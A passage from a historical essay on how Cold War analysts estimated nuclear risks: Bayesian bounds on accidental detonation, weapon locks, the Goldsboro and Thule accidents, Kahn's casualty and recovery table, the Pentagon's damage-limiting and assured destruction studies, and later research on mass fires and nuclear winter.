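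new probability of p ∝ prior probability of p × (1 − p)^n

Two hypothetical officials both think the risk of an accidental explosion is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1 million per operation. The pessimist gives each value a probability of 50 percent. After 10,000 safe operations, he lowers the probability of the higher risk to 27 percent and puts the chance of an explosion in the next 100,000 operations at 34 percent. The optimist starts with only a 1 percent probability of the higher risk. After the same safe operations, she lowers it to 0.4 percent and puts the chance of an explosion at about 10 percent, almost the same as before. An official who started by calling an accident impossible would keep the probability at zero after any number of safe operations, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

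More evidence brings the pessimist and the optimist closer to agreement. After 110,000 safe operations, even the pessimist would give the higher risk a probability of less than 1 in 50,000. But if they disagreed over whether the risk was 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100 million, those operations would barely change their views, because a clean record would be very likely at either risk. The risks that mattered to the Air Force were in this range. The Bayesian method has the advantage that the prior can include other evidence, such as tests of a weapon's circuits, but when the record is short, the answer depends mostly on the prior.

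Officials had already tried to set a limit on the risk. *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, by the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, describes a criterion that would allow accidental explosions to kill, on average, about as many Americans a year as natural disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Hellman does not endorse the criterion, but it illustrates the difficulty of showing that such a limit has been met. With invented figures, suppose disasters kill 300 people a year and an explosion would kill 100,000. The acceptable chance of an explosion is then 0.3 percent a year, which, divided among 3,000 weapons, is 1 in 1 million per weapon per year. If its only evidence were a record without accidental explosions, the Air Force would need 3 million weapon-years, or 1,000 years with that many weapons, to show that it met the standard.

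### When the operations are not alike

This arithmetic treats the operations as interchangeable, but in 1958 they were not. If 9,700 of the 10,000 safe operations had involved bombs without their capsules, only 300 would have tested the sealed-pit design. The upper bound for a sealed-pit weapon would then be 3/300, or 1 percent, about 33 times as high as the bound from the whole record.

Most operations also put no stress on a weapon. Storing a bomb in a bunker for a year reveals little about how it would behave in a burning aircraft, so the accident record might be a better one to use. In the early 1960s, Goldstein and Miller wrote in *Accidental War* that critics could point to 50 known weapon failures without a nuclear explosion. Treating these as 50 equal trials gives an upper bound of about 6 percent on the chance of a nuclear explosion per failure. That bound is not reassuring, although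 the failures probably varied a great deal in severity.

The assumption that operations are independent is just as doubtful. If 100 crews each perform 100 operations, and whether an accident can happen depends entirely on how a crew was trained, then the 10,000 operations amount to only 100 trials, and the bound is 3 percent per crew. A design flaw reduces the number of independent trials even further, because every weapon of that type shares it.

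The method works worst for unauthorized explosions. A person who wants to set off a bomb chooses when to try, and safe handling by thousands of others is no evidence about him. In January 1958 an Air Force safety group warned that anyone who understood the circuits of a new missile warhead could detonate it with a little equipment and time. As Stevens recounts, the group said the same of every other warhead it had studied, and regarded guards as the main protection.

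Iklé's main proposals did not depend on a precise estimate of the risk. A lock that stops nine out of ten unauthorized attempts cuts the risk of unauthorized use by 90 percent, however large that risk is. The size of the risk affects how much to spend on locks, but because a single failure could destroy a city, a cheap lock is worth having across a very wide range of risk levels.

### Sensors, two-person control and coded locks

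Iklé proposed locks on the weapons and wider use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing unless they detected the conditions of real use. In a recollection reposted as *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), he later wrote that he had recommended always having two people in charge of critical controls, and that Curtis LeMay, by then a senior Air Force general in Washington, ordered his officers to carry out every recommendation. Stevens's history suggests that events were more complicated.

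Work on the sensors had already begun when Iklé's memorandum appeared. Bob Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, responded to the safety group's warning in January 1958 by adding switches that would close only under the acceleration of flight. Sandia planned to supply kits for existing warheads by August 1959. The principle was to rely on a condition that a weapon undergoes only in use. The textbook *Security Engineering* gives the examples of missile warheads, which had to experience zero gravity, and artillery shells, which had to experience an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity.

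The military had reservations about the devices. An Army officer feared that a switch designed to close as a warhead reentered the atmosphere might interfere with arming it, so Sandia's engineers turned the switch around so that it responded to the launch instead. Sandia called the devices "goofproofers", and the Air Force replied that it had no "goof-off" personnel.

Two-person control has several possible sources. Stevens credits the thinking of John Rawlings, an Air Force lieutenant colonel on the early safety groups, who realized that hardware alone could not make weapons safe enough and that the groups had to account for how people behaved. Rawlings was working on this in 1957 and 1958, around the same time as Iklé, so either could have influenced the other.

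The coded lock took longer. Nuclear demolition charges, which soldiers carry to their targets, never experience unusual acceleration that a sensor could detect. Don Wilkes of Sandia therefore invented a switch that closed when it received a series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. In 1960 two colleagues described it to Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. That December Agnew accompanied members of Congress to Europe, where they found that American control over weapons assigned to allies was weak. Representative Chet Holifield later complained that an Italian soldier could take the launch key from the American officer by hitting him with a blackjack. Agnew saw that Wilkes's switch could solve this problem.

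In 1961 and 1962, three official committees studied the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons, and some of the studies concluded that guards were enough. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO. The military insisted on calling the locks "permissive" rather than "prescribed" action links, which made them sound less like a restraint on commanders.

LeMay may well have acted quickly on two-person control, but he cannot have installed coded locks in 1958. RAND's best claim is to an indirect influence on the locks. Stevens says the Livermore weapons laboratory had begun research on preventing unauthorized use by about 1958, partly in conjunction with Iklé's work. Sandia later adapted Livermore's design for a lock that was much harder to tamper with. Iklé had recommended locks before Sandia found a use for its switch, and this probably helped prepare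 officials to accept them. He did not invent the device, and the immediate reason for Kennedy's order was concern about allied custody. Both accounts come from participants with a reason to favor their own side.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two 4-megaton bombs fell from it. According to reports published by the National Security Archive (2022), the forces on one bomb during the breakup pulled out the lanyards that connected it to the plane. Its parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through the normal arming sequence except for one step. The arm/safe switch was still in the "safe" position, and Sandia concluded that only this switch had prevented a catastrophe. The other bomb's parachute did not open, so it completed less of the sequence before it broke apart on the ground.

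The accident exposed a flaw in a common way of calculating safety. Suppose an explosion requires four steps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening by mistake. If the steps are independent, the chance of all four is 1 in 100 million. But if the breakup of an aircraft triggers three of them at once, the chance of an explosion in that accident is 1 in 100. The safeguards had looked independent because engineers pictured separate electrical faults, but a falling bomb went through much of the same process as it would in an attack.

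Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made this type of bomb respond better to the accident. According to Stevens, the modification kits were in the supply pipeline, and after the crash the Air Force kept the bombs in storage until it had installed the kits. He knew of no procedure for checking whether the services installed such improvements on time. A calculation based on the improved design would not have applied to the bombs the Air Force was then flying.

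In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker near Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over farmland. Two years later a B-52 with a fire on board crashed onto the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and the explosive in all four of its bombs detonated. None of these six detonations caused a nuclear explosion, which was encouraging evidence for designs meant to prevent one when the conventional explosive goes off at a single point. But six detonations without a nuclear explosion are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 39 percent, and the four at Thule were hardly independent, so the engineers' confidence had to come mainly from tests and physics.

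After the Thule crash, SAC stopped flying armed bombers on routine airborne alert, which reduced the risk without anyone having to estimate it. Two months after the crash, the Pentagon official Carl Walske required that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion in new weapons be below 1 in 1 billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below 1 in 1 million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Nobody could verify the second figure from experience, since that would take about 3 million severe accidents. Sandia's engineers instead designed a few parts whose behavior they could predict. Strong switches would keep electricity away from the detonators, and other essential parts would reliably fail in a fire before the switches did.

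Older weapons remained in service. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be retired or modified, but the responsible agencies mostly delayed. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, "even a partial one" (Reese, *DoD nuclear mishaps*). Goldsboro did not change that record, but anyone who read Sandia's report had good reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

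### From a weapon accident to a nuclear war

An accidental explosion would lead to war only if leaders mistook it for an attack or thought the other side would mistake it for one. RAND's *The Aftermath of a Single Nuclear Detonation by Accident or Sabotage* examined this possibility, including the case in which an enemy disguises sabotage as an American accident. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling listed false alarms and deliberate mischief among the ways a war might begin. Like Wohlstetter, he argued for forces that could survive an attack.

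The chance of war by this route is the chance of an explosion multiplied by the chance that leaders respond to it with war. If the first is 1 in 1,000 a year and the second is between 1 and 50 percent, the result is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 2,000 a year. Engineers can reduce the chance of an explosion and learn something about it by testing components, but the chance that leaders respond with war depends on who is in office and how frightened they are.

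Hellman has been the most persistent defender of estimating the total risk. He proposes probabilistic risk analysis, which breaks a disaster into a chain of smaller failures and estimates the probability of each. He admits that the method suits a cooling pump, which either works or does not, better than a crisis, which can be more or less dangerous. But he argues that an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can still be useful, because a risk of 1 percent a year calls for a very different policy from a risk of 1 in 100 million.

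The absence of nuclear war so far can rule out the highest estimates of the annual risk. Elsewhere Hellman calls 10 percent a year "almost surely too high". At that rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years since the first Soviet atomic test would have been only 0.03 percent. The chance is 46 percent at 1 percent a year and 93 percent at 0.1 percent, so the record does little to distinguish between those two rates. Yet the chance of war over the next century is 63 percent at the higher rate and 10 percent at the lower. The record is even weaker evidence if a nuclear war could have killed everyone who would now be alive to examine it, because survivors would see no past war whatever the risk had been.

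Years also differ from one another more than weapon operations do. If most of the risk comes in a few crises, 77 years may contain only about ten trials, and ten crises without a nuclear war would leave an upper bound of 26 percent on the probability of one in the next crisis. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, therefore recommends looking closely at individual cases. He identifies twelve in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously contemplated using them or might have considered it, and another thirteen close calls involving an accidental or unauthorized detonation. *What Are the Odds* (2013) similarly argues for Bayesian methods because classical statistics are inadequate when data are so scarce. But an analyst still has to decide how to interpret a close call. Goldsboro could count as a near-disaster or as proof that the last safeguard worked, and an analyst could use either interpretation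 in a Bayesian calculation.

Another approach is to draw a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause a disaster. In a later report, RAND researchers used simple fault trees to examine how the United States and Russia might enter a nuclear conflict unintentionally, for example through a false warning of attack or the escalation of a conventional war. Such a diagram can show where an extra safeguard would help, but it is harder to turn into a probability. If there were one serious false alarm a year, a 1 percent chance that commanders believed it, and a 10 percent chance that a president then launched, the probability of a launch would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. If each of the two percentages is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the probability could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000 a year.

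Critics see little value in such uncertain numbers. "There are no experts on Accidental War," Goldstein and Miller wrote, only people who read newspapers and RAND reports with more or less imagination. Stevens, who had worked in weapon safety for three decades, wanted the public to understand that even the risk of an unintentional detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". Calculating an acceptable level of risk still leaves the problem of showing that the actual risk is no higher. In a post for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman applied the 1957 criterion to nuclear terrorism and found that the highest "acceptable" risk would be 0.5 percent a year. Establishing from the record alone that the risk was that low would require 600 years without an attack.

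The US Department of Defense eventually asked for advice on methods of analyzing nuclear risk. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reviews the strengths and weaknesses of different approaches. The public version of the study's second phase (National Academies, 2024) examines the role of assumptions in US security strategy. The Pentagon still needed such a review more than sixty years after Iklé's memorandum, which suggests that no method had won general acceptance.

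In 1975, Iklé, then head of the US arms control agency, told the National Security Council that launching missiles on warning of an attack was dangerous and "accident prone". Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, implied that better controls could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. Iklé could make his argument without knowing the annual probability of a false alarm, because launching on warning removes the time to discover the mistake. A numerical estimate would have been more useful for deciding how much deterrence to give up to reduce the risk of an accidental launch, but for that decision the two men would also have had to guess how Soviet leaders would behave.

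## Estimating the damage of a nuclear war, 1958 to 1968

Iklé's group had studied how likely a nuclear disaster was. Herman Kahn, who had already written about the pitfalls of systems analysis, wanted to know how bad a nuclear war would be. He thought the damage depended on what the government did beforehand, while many people assumed an all-out war would kill nearly everyone or at least end civilization. In the 1960s, Pentagon analysts studied the same problem with better data to decide how much to spend on defenses and how many weapons the United States needed.

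### Kahn's table of deaths and recovery

In the late 1950s Kahn led a study of shelters, fallout and economic recovery, which RAND paid for with its own money. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) gives two reasons for the work: civil defense might give the nation a reasonable chance of surviving a war that its forces won, and it might give the government more freedom of action. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) concluded that a thermonuclear war would be "a limited catastrophe" whose limits might depend sharply on prewar preparations. He thought that for at least the next ten or fifteen years, the country could come fairly close to preserving its prewar society.

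His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains the best-known result, a table of what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states".

| Americans killed | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn had some analysis behind his claim that recovery could take as little as ten years. He divided the United States into an "A country" of the fifty or so largest metropolitan areas and a "B country" of smaller cities, towns and farmland. If an attack destroyed the whole A country, the B country would still have most of the nation's farms and mines and much of its industry. He judged that the B country could rebuild the A country in about ten years.

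The rest of the table looks more like a rule of thumb. In four of the seven rows, the number of years is exactly half the number of millions killed, and in the others it is close to half. But deaths and economic damage need not go together. An attack on evacuated cities could destroy most of the country's factories but kill relatively few people, while fallout from an attack on missile bases could kill millions and leave the factories standing.

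Kahn openly listed seven optimistic assumptions he had made, including that survivors would quickly patch up the economy, that they would keep their habits of work and thrift, and that the effects his team had neglected would turn out to be unimportant. The last is very hard to test, because an analyst cannot easily estimate the importance of an effect nobody has thought to study.

Later analysts most doubted the assumption that the economy could be patched up. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), written for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, describes a large nuclear exchange as a calamity without precedent in human history. The chapters reproduced by the Atomic Archive identify organization as the most serious obstacle to American recovery. People will not leave home to work if they expect looters to rob the house, and they will not work for long without reliable payment.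 Preventing looting and ensuring payment both require a stronger government than the one likely to emerge from the war. According to the same chapters, the course of the Soviet economy after an attack is "unpredictable", and its failure could kill as many people as the attack itself. If the same were true of the United States, an attack that killed 40 million Americans could lead to 80 million deaths in total, raising the recovery time in Kahn's table from 20 years to 50.

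### Twenty million dead or forty million

Kahn's main argument was that if a war could kill either 20 million or 40 million Americans, a measure that made the lower figure more likely could save 20 million lives, and it would be foolish to ignore it just because both outcomes were horrible. The argument does not depend on the exact numbers. In 1958, his *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* recommended starting with a modest government program costing about $500 million.

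Many readers found the table morally repellent, but there was also a practical objection, that shelters might make war more likely. Suppose shelters would reduce the deaths in a war from 80 million to 40 million. If the chance of war is 1 percent a year, they reduce expected deaths from 800,000 a year to 400,000. But if leaders who feel safer take more risks, and the chance of war rises above 2 percent a year, expected deaths are higher with shelters than without them.

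This was a fair worry because RAND hoped that civil defense would affect how leaders behaved. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) distinguished deterring a direct attack on the United States from using strategic threats to deter other very provocative acts. A government is more likely to make such threats, and an enemy to believe them, if it expects its population to survive. Kahn could reply that credible threats would prevent the provocations that lead to war. Neither side had any data to estimate the size of these effects.

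### What it cost to save a life

Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, led a much more detailed study. He worked for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's Director of Defense Research and Engineering. In his RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) recalls being asked to join a study group with 18 separate issues and no clear method. He suggested combining several of the issues into one question about how far the United States could limit the damage from a Soviet attack and which defenses would do it most cheaply. The group's leader did not have time for this, so Brown told Kent to do it himself.

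Kent's first version, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Damage Limiting*, was finished in January 1964. The analysts estimated that, with no new shelters, 30 percent of Americans would survive an attack on cities by 400 Soviet missiles combined with a separate attack on military targets. The table shows the effect of spending more on shelters. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, gives the cost of each additional percentage point of the population saved, compared with the program in the row above.

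| Shelter program | Total cost | Americans surviving | Cost of each additional point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million fallout spaces | $0.07 billion | 38% | $0.01 billion |
| 230 million fallout spaces | $5.8 billion | 52% | $0.4 billion |
| Fallout spaces, plus blast shelters in the 22 largest urban areas | $16.2 billion | 58% | $1.7 billion |
| Fallout spaces, plus blast shelters in the 100 largest urban areas | $22.4 billion | 60% | $3.1 billion |

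The analysts themselves reported the average cost per point, which was $0.75 billion for the largest program. This average understates the cost per point of the last step by a factor of four because it includes the very cheap fallout spaces at the start.

Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara saw the early results and ordered a larger effort. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Office of Civil Defense each studied their own kind of defense, and Kent's team combined the results in the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), completed in September. Fallout shelters again ranked first. For $5.2 billion, the country could build 240 million spaces and save about 24 percent of a population of 210 million, or about 50 million people, across a wide range of attacks. That is roughly $100 per life saved if the war happened. Extending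 blast shelters from 23 cities to 100 would cost more than $1,100 for each additional life saved.

### Dividing the money among the defenses

After fallout shelters, the planners had to choose among missile interceptors, defenses against bombers, antisubmarine forces, and American missiles that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. Kent's team compared them by the cost of offsetting another thousand pounds of Soviet missile payload. If one defense could do this for $10 million and another for $20 million, a planner should move money to the first until its cost rose to match the second's. When the last dollar spent on each defense buys the same protection, shifting money among them cannot save more lives.

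Missile defense became more expensive as the share of Americans to be saved rose. Offsetting another kilopound with defenses around the cities cost $9.5 million at 70 percent, $20 million at 80 percent and $67 million at 90 percent. For goals up to about 75 percent, the best plan included only around $2 billion for hunting submarines. Above that level it included about $15 billion, because the alternatives had become so costly.

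The choice of criterion also mattered. At heavy levels of attack, blast shelters saved about as many people per dollar as missile defense if 90 percent of the shelter spaces were occupied. Kent's team chose missile defense partly because it also protected factories, and partly because the team doubted that so many people would reach the shelters in time. Contractors working on civil defense objected, and they had a reasonable case if lives saved were the only criterion.

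The same reasoning applied to missiles in a dispute with the Air Force. Kent wanted to plan for one American missile against each Soviet silo, but an Air Force general wanted two. The team assumed that each missile had a 60 percent chance of destroying a silo, while the general insisted on 90 percent. A second missile helps only if the first fails. At 60 percent, it adds 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percentage points, to the chance of destroying the silo. At 90 percent, it adds only 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 points, so the general's higher estimate weakened his own case for buying more missiles.

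### The price of cancelling the gain

For the main case, a Soviet force costing $37 billion, Kent says the United States would have to spend $28 billion to save 70 percent of its people, and more than 60 million Americans would die even if everything worked. The best way to divide the money was $5.2 billion for fallout shelters, $12.8 billion for missile defense, about $6 billion for missiles aimed at Soviet forces, about $3 billion for bomber defense and about $1 billion for hunting submarines.

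At first sight, this comparison favors the defender, who spends about 80 cents for every Soviet dollar. But that ratio is an average over the whole Soviet force, and the Soviet Union could choose the cheapest way to add to it. The summary study includes a case in which it buys another $12 billion of land-based missiles and nothing else. (The study's table puts the cost of saving 70 percent at $31.4 billion, slightly more than Kent's figure, perhaps because of a different way of counting costs.)

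| | Soviet spending | US cost to save 70% | US cost to save 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | $37 billion | $31.4 billion | $51.6 billion |
| With more land-based missiles | $49 billion | $47.4 billion | $77.0 billion |
| Increase | $12 billion | $16.0 billion | $25.4 billion |

For each additional dollar the Soviet Union spent, the United States would have to spend $1.33 to keep 70 percent of its people alive, or $2.12 to keep 85 percent alive. These ratios are much stronger evidence against large defenses than the average ratio, because they show what would happen if the Soviet Union responded. With its larger economy, the United States might have been able to afford such a race for a while, but it would have had to keep outspending the Soviet Union just to stay at the same level of danger.

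Kent gives another reason for pessimism, which is harder to accept. He recalls that the published ratios used the official ruble-dollar exchange rate, and that the corrected ratios shown to McNamara were about 2 to 1 at 70 percent and perhaps 6 to 1 at 90 percent. But the summary study states that its prices for Soviet weapons already assumed American manufacturers had built them. Kent was writing more than forty years later and had lost many of the original graphs, so he may have misremembered the reason for the correction.

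The ratios were also uncertain. In January, Kent's team had estimated that saving about 69 percent of Americans would cost 1.9 times as much as the Soviet attack force, or 2.6 times if the Soviet Union spread out its missiles so that each one needed a separate American attack. In September, the ratio for 70 percent was about 0.8. The later study included more kinds of defense and a smaller attack on military targets, among other changes. Officials could have learned little from these figures about the exact cost of high levels of survival, but both studies found that they were very expensive to maintain.

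### What happened if the other side fired first

The September estimates also depended on who struck first. In the main case, American missiles attacked while every Soviet land-based missile was still in its silo, and only about 22 percent of the Soviet missile payload survived. If the Soviet Union fired everything at American cities first, the share of Americans who survived would fall by about 14 percentage points, or nearly 30 million people. Against a larger Soviet force, a $54.5 billion defense designed to save 80 percent of the population would save only 56 percent.

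A government that relied on such a defense would therefore have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. Its opponent would know this and have more reason to strike first as well. Wohlstetter had made the same argument about vulnerable bombers. The United States could instead design its defenses for a Soviet first strike, which would save another 5 to 12 percent of the population if one came. But it would give up the benefit of destroying Soviet missiles in their silos.

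The team also tested how errors in its assumptions would change the results. Doubling the cost of any one kind of defense raised the total cost by at most 25 percent, because planners could buy more of the others. But if the terminal defenses around cities failed completely, up to 20 percent more of the population would die. The estimates were therefore much less sensitive to errors about prices than to errors about whether a weapon would work in its first real battle.

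McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it. According to Kent, he suggested negotiating a treaty to restrict nationwide defenses, which might make it possible to limit offensive weapons too. Kent also says that the Pentagon dropped limiting damage as an objective from its main planning document in 1964. The change was probably more gradual, since McNamara still listed it as an objective when he addressed Congress in February 1965. But he refused to pay for the large defenses it would have required, and his successors faced the question again in the missile defense debate of 1969.

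Some analysts were less pessimistic. *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* says that a well-protected Soviet force could do great damage whatever the United States did, but argues that the chance of the Soviet Union building one by 1970 was too low to justify despair. The paper reasonably criticizes the assumption that an opponent always makes the best choice. But by 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles, mostly in hardened silos, and was sending modern missile submarines on patrol.

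### The assured destruction curve

Because large defenses looked unpromising, McNamara relied more heavily on assured destruction, the ability to destroy a stated share of Soviet people and industry after absorbing an attack. This reversed the damage-limiting problem, with the Soviet Union now the side trying to limit damage. Kent's team estimated that against an American force costing $14.4 billion, the Soviet Union would have to spend $45 billion to save 70 percent of its people and $82 billion to save 80 percent.

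Alain Enthoven, a former RAND economist who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, and his colleague Wayne Smith later published the calculation behind the standard in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The book gives the damage that different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to a Soviet population of 247 million. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed | Deaths per additional warhead |
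|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 million | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 million | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 million | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 44% | 77% | 33,000 |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 47% | 77% | 18,000 |

The first warheads would hit the biggest cities, and later ones would hit smaller and smaller places. Kent's team had found the same pattern. In 1959 the 306 largest Soviet cities held only 28 percent of the population. With the growth expected by 1970, and with fallout shelters for everyone, 325 megatons on the cities would kill about 20 percent of Soviet citizens. Killing each further 10 percent would take another 465 megatons, then another 835, and then about 3,900 more.

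Enthoven and Smith explained that the United States stopped adding to its forces mainly because more weapons would add little destruction. The curve for industry supports their explanation, since doubling the warheads from 100 to 200 destroys another 13 percent of Soviet industry, doubling them again to 400 destroys another 4 percent, and going to 800 destroys another 1 percent.

The curve for population has a less clear stopping point. Doubling the number of warheads from 100 to 200 would kill another 15 million people, and each of the next three doublings would kill 20 to 22 million more. The deaths per additional warhead fall steadily, but no single point stands out. An analyst who cared only about population could have chosen 200, 400 or 800 warheads with about equal justification.

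In 1965 McNamara told Congress that losing a quarter to a third of its population and about two-thirds of its industry would be intolerable for any industrial nation. By 1968 he had lowered these figures to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of the industry. Neither version rested on evidence about how much loss would deter Soviet leaders. The curve showed only how much more destruction each added warhead would cause. If the loss of Moscow alone would have deterred Soviet leaders, even 100 warheads were far more than enough. But they might have been willing to lose 74 million people, and in that case the threat would have failed even though adding warheads was an inefficient way to kill more.

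The standard was still useful inside the Pentagon, because the Air Force wanted many more missiles and McNamara needed a reason to limit the number. A limit based on diminishing returns was much better than none, and easier to defend than a guess about Soviet psychology. But McNamara presented the standard as the amount of damage that deterrence required, which made a budget decision look like a finding about the Soviet Union.

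### The missing fires

These calculations mostly counted deaths from blast and fallout. In the January version, analysts working for the Director of Defense Research and Engineering limited themselves to "high confidence attacks" and left out measures such as exploding weapons at high altitude to increase the effects of heat. This made sense for a planner who wanted to be sure of destroying a target, but less sense for estimating deaths, because an effect that is difficult to predict can still be very large.

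In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden argues that American planners ignored fire for half a century even though it had caused much of the destruction at Hiroshima. The flash from a nuclear explosion ignites fires over a wide area at almost the same time. The hot air above them rises and pulls in strong winds from every side, which feed the fires and merge them. In such a mass fire, people in basements and shelters can die from heat or carbon monoxide even if the building above them survives the blast.

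Fire also becomes more important as weapons get bigger. As a rough approximation, if Y is the power of the weapon,

area destroyed by blast ∝ Y^(2/3)

area ignited by heat ∝ Y

A one-megaton weapon is about 67 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By these formulas, it would destroy about 16 times the area by blast but ignite 67 times the area, so fire would become about four times as important relative to blast. Clouds and haze would reduce the difference by absorbing some of the heat.

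Eden attributes this mainly to how organizations work. The Air Force had entered the Second World War committed to destroying particular factories with explosives. It hired experts on blast, who developed good methods for predicting it, and their success made it seem natural to keep studying blast. Planners said that fire depended too much on the weather and the buildings' contents to be predicted reliably. Eden replies that much of this uncertainty came from a lack of research, and that a mass fire started by a large weapon would be more predictable than an ordinary city fire. By the early 1990s, researchers had developed a method for including fire, but the government did not adopt it for its war plans.

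Her explanation is mostly convincing, although planners also had an honest reason for caution. A general who must destroy a command post cannot count on a fire spreading to it. But leaving fire out of the estimates increased the number of weapons that the military appeared to need. Kent recalls a similar dispute in 1960, when the Army and Navy accused the Air Force of exaggerating how hard it was to destroy Soviet industrial targets, and feared that this would be used to justify more weapons.

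If including fire doubled the area in which each warhead kills people, 200 warheads would do roughly the damage shown for 400 in Enthoven and Smith's table, killing 30 percent of the Soviet population instead of 21 percent. Their curve would have the same general shape, but the United States would need half as many weapons to reach any point on it.

### Smoke and the climate

At the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped found after leaving RAND, Ayres (1965) summarized research on environmental damage, including case studies of past disasters such as the eruption of Krakatau. But nobody modeled how smoke from the fires would affect sunlight until 1982, when the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that burning forests and fuel could darken much of the Northern Hemisphere.

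A year later, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues used a simple climate model to estimate the effects of a 5,000-megaton war. They found that temperatures in the interior of continents could fall to between −15 and −25 °C, and called the result "nuclear winter". They also found that 100 megatons exploded over cities could have severe effects, because the smoke depended more on what burned than on the weapons' total power. Their model left out the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found a milder cooling, closer to autumn than winter, though still dangerous for crops.

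The dispute resumed in 2007, when Alan Robock and his colleagues used a modern climate model. They assumed a large war would put 150 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their model, sunlight heated the soot, which rose above the rain clouds and stayed there for years. The simulated global average surface temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C. A 2022 study led by Lili Xia estimated that the resulting famine could kill more than 5 billion people.

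Critics mostly question the amount of soot. It is the product of several uncertain numbers:

soot in the upper atmosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that rises high enough

Suppose fires burn 20,000 square kilometers and 2 percent of the fuel becomes soot. If there are 20 kilograms of fuel per square meter and 80 percent of the soot rises high enough, the total reaching that height is 6.4 million tons. With 5 kilograms of fuel per square meter and 5 percent of the soot rising that high, the total is only 0.1 million tons. The totals differ by a factor of 64, although the fires cover the same area.

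Researchers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, led by Jon Reisner, published a result near the low end in 2018. They simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 small weapons and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock's group objected that the Los Alamos team had modeled the fire on a suburb of Atlanta, which had much less to burn than a dense city. In 2020 a team at the Livermore laboratory found that fires with dense fuel could cool the climate for years, while fires with less fuel had little effect.

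Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), traces the effects of the explosions through fires, smoke and climate to crops and society. It identifies large gaps in knowledge, especially about what would burn and how much smoke would rise high enough to last, and calls for more research. A severe nuclear winter therefore remains a serious possibility after a large war on cities, but nobody has a well-supported probability for it. A scientific panel appointed by the United Nations is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

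### Which conclusions survive the omissions?

Kent's case against large defenses becomes stronger. If each warhead that gets through destroys a larger area, saving the same number of people requires stopping more warheads. Smoke from burning Soviet cities would also spread around the hemisphere, and American interceptors could not stop it. If the smoke caused severe cooling, some of the 70 percent of Americans whom the defenses had saved would starve.

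The recommendation to build fallout shelters first is less well supported. Kent's team estimated that if an attack put 6,400 megatons on military targets and none on cities, shelters would save a fifth of the population, and 90 percent of Americans would survive. Mass fires in cities would matter less in that case, so much of the benefit would probably remain. In a heavy attack on cities, many of the shelters would be inside the fires. People in the countryside could survive the fallout but would need food for much longer than the few weeks they expected to spend underground.

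The argument for stopping at the flat part of the curve still holds, but not the number of weapons it was used to justify. A Cato Institute study argues that analysts have "greatly understated" the damage nuclear war would do to society, and raises the possibility that they have therefore overstated the number of weapons that deterrence requires. Fire damage alone probably means they have. Climate effects are another reason for restraint, since a country that destroyed enough cities could starve its own people even if nobody fired back.

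Kahn's recovery times are the least reliable of these results. He assumed that the effects he left out would be unimportant, but fire and smoke might be among the most important. His argument that degrees of disaster matter holds up well. If smoke comes mainly from cities, a war that spared them could be far less deadly than one that did not, even with the same number of weapons. Assured destruction required targeting cities, but a planner who took the higher smoke estimates seriously would try to avoid doing so.

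## The missile defense debate of 1969 and the audit of its calculations

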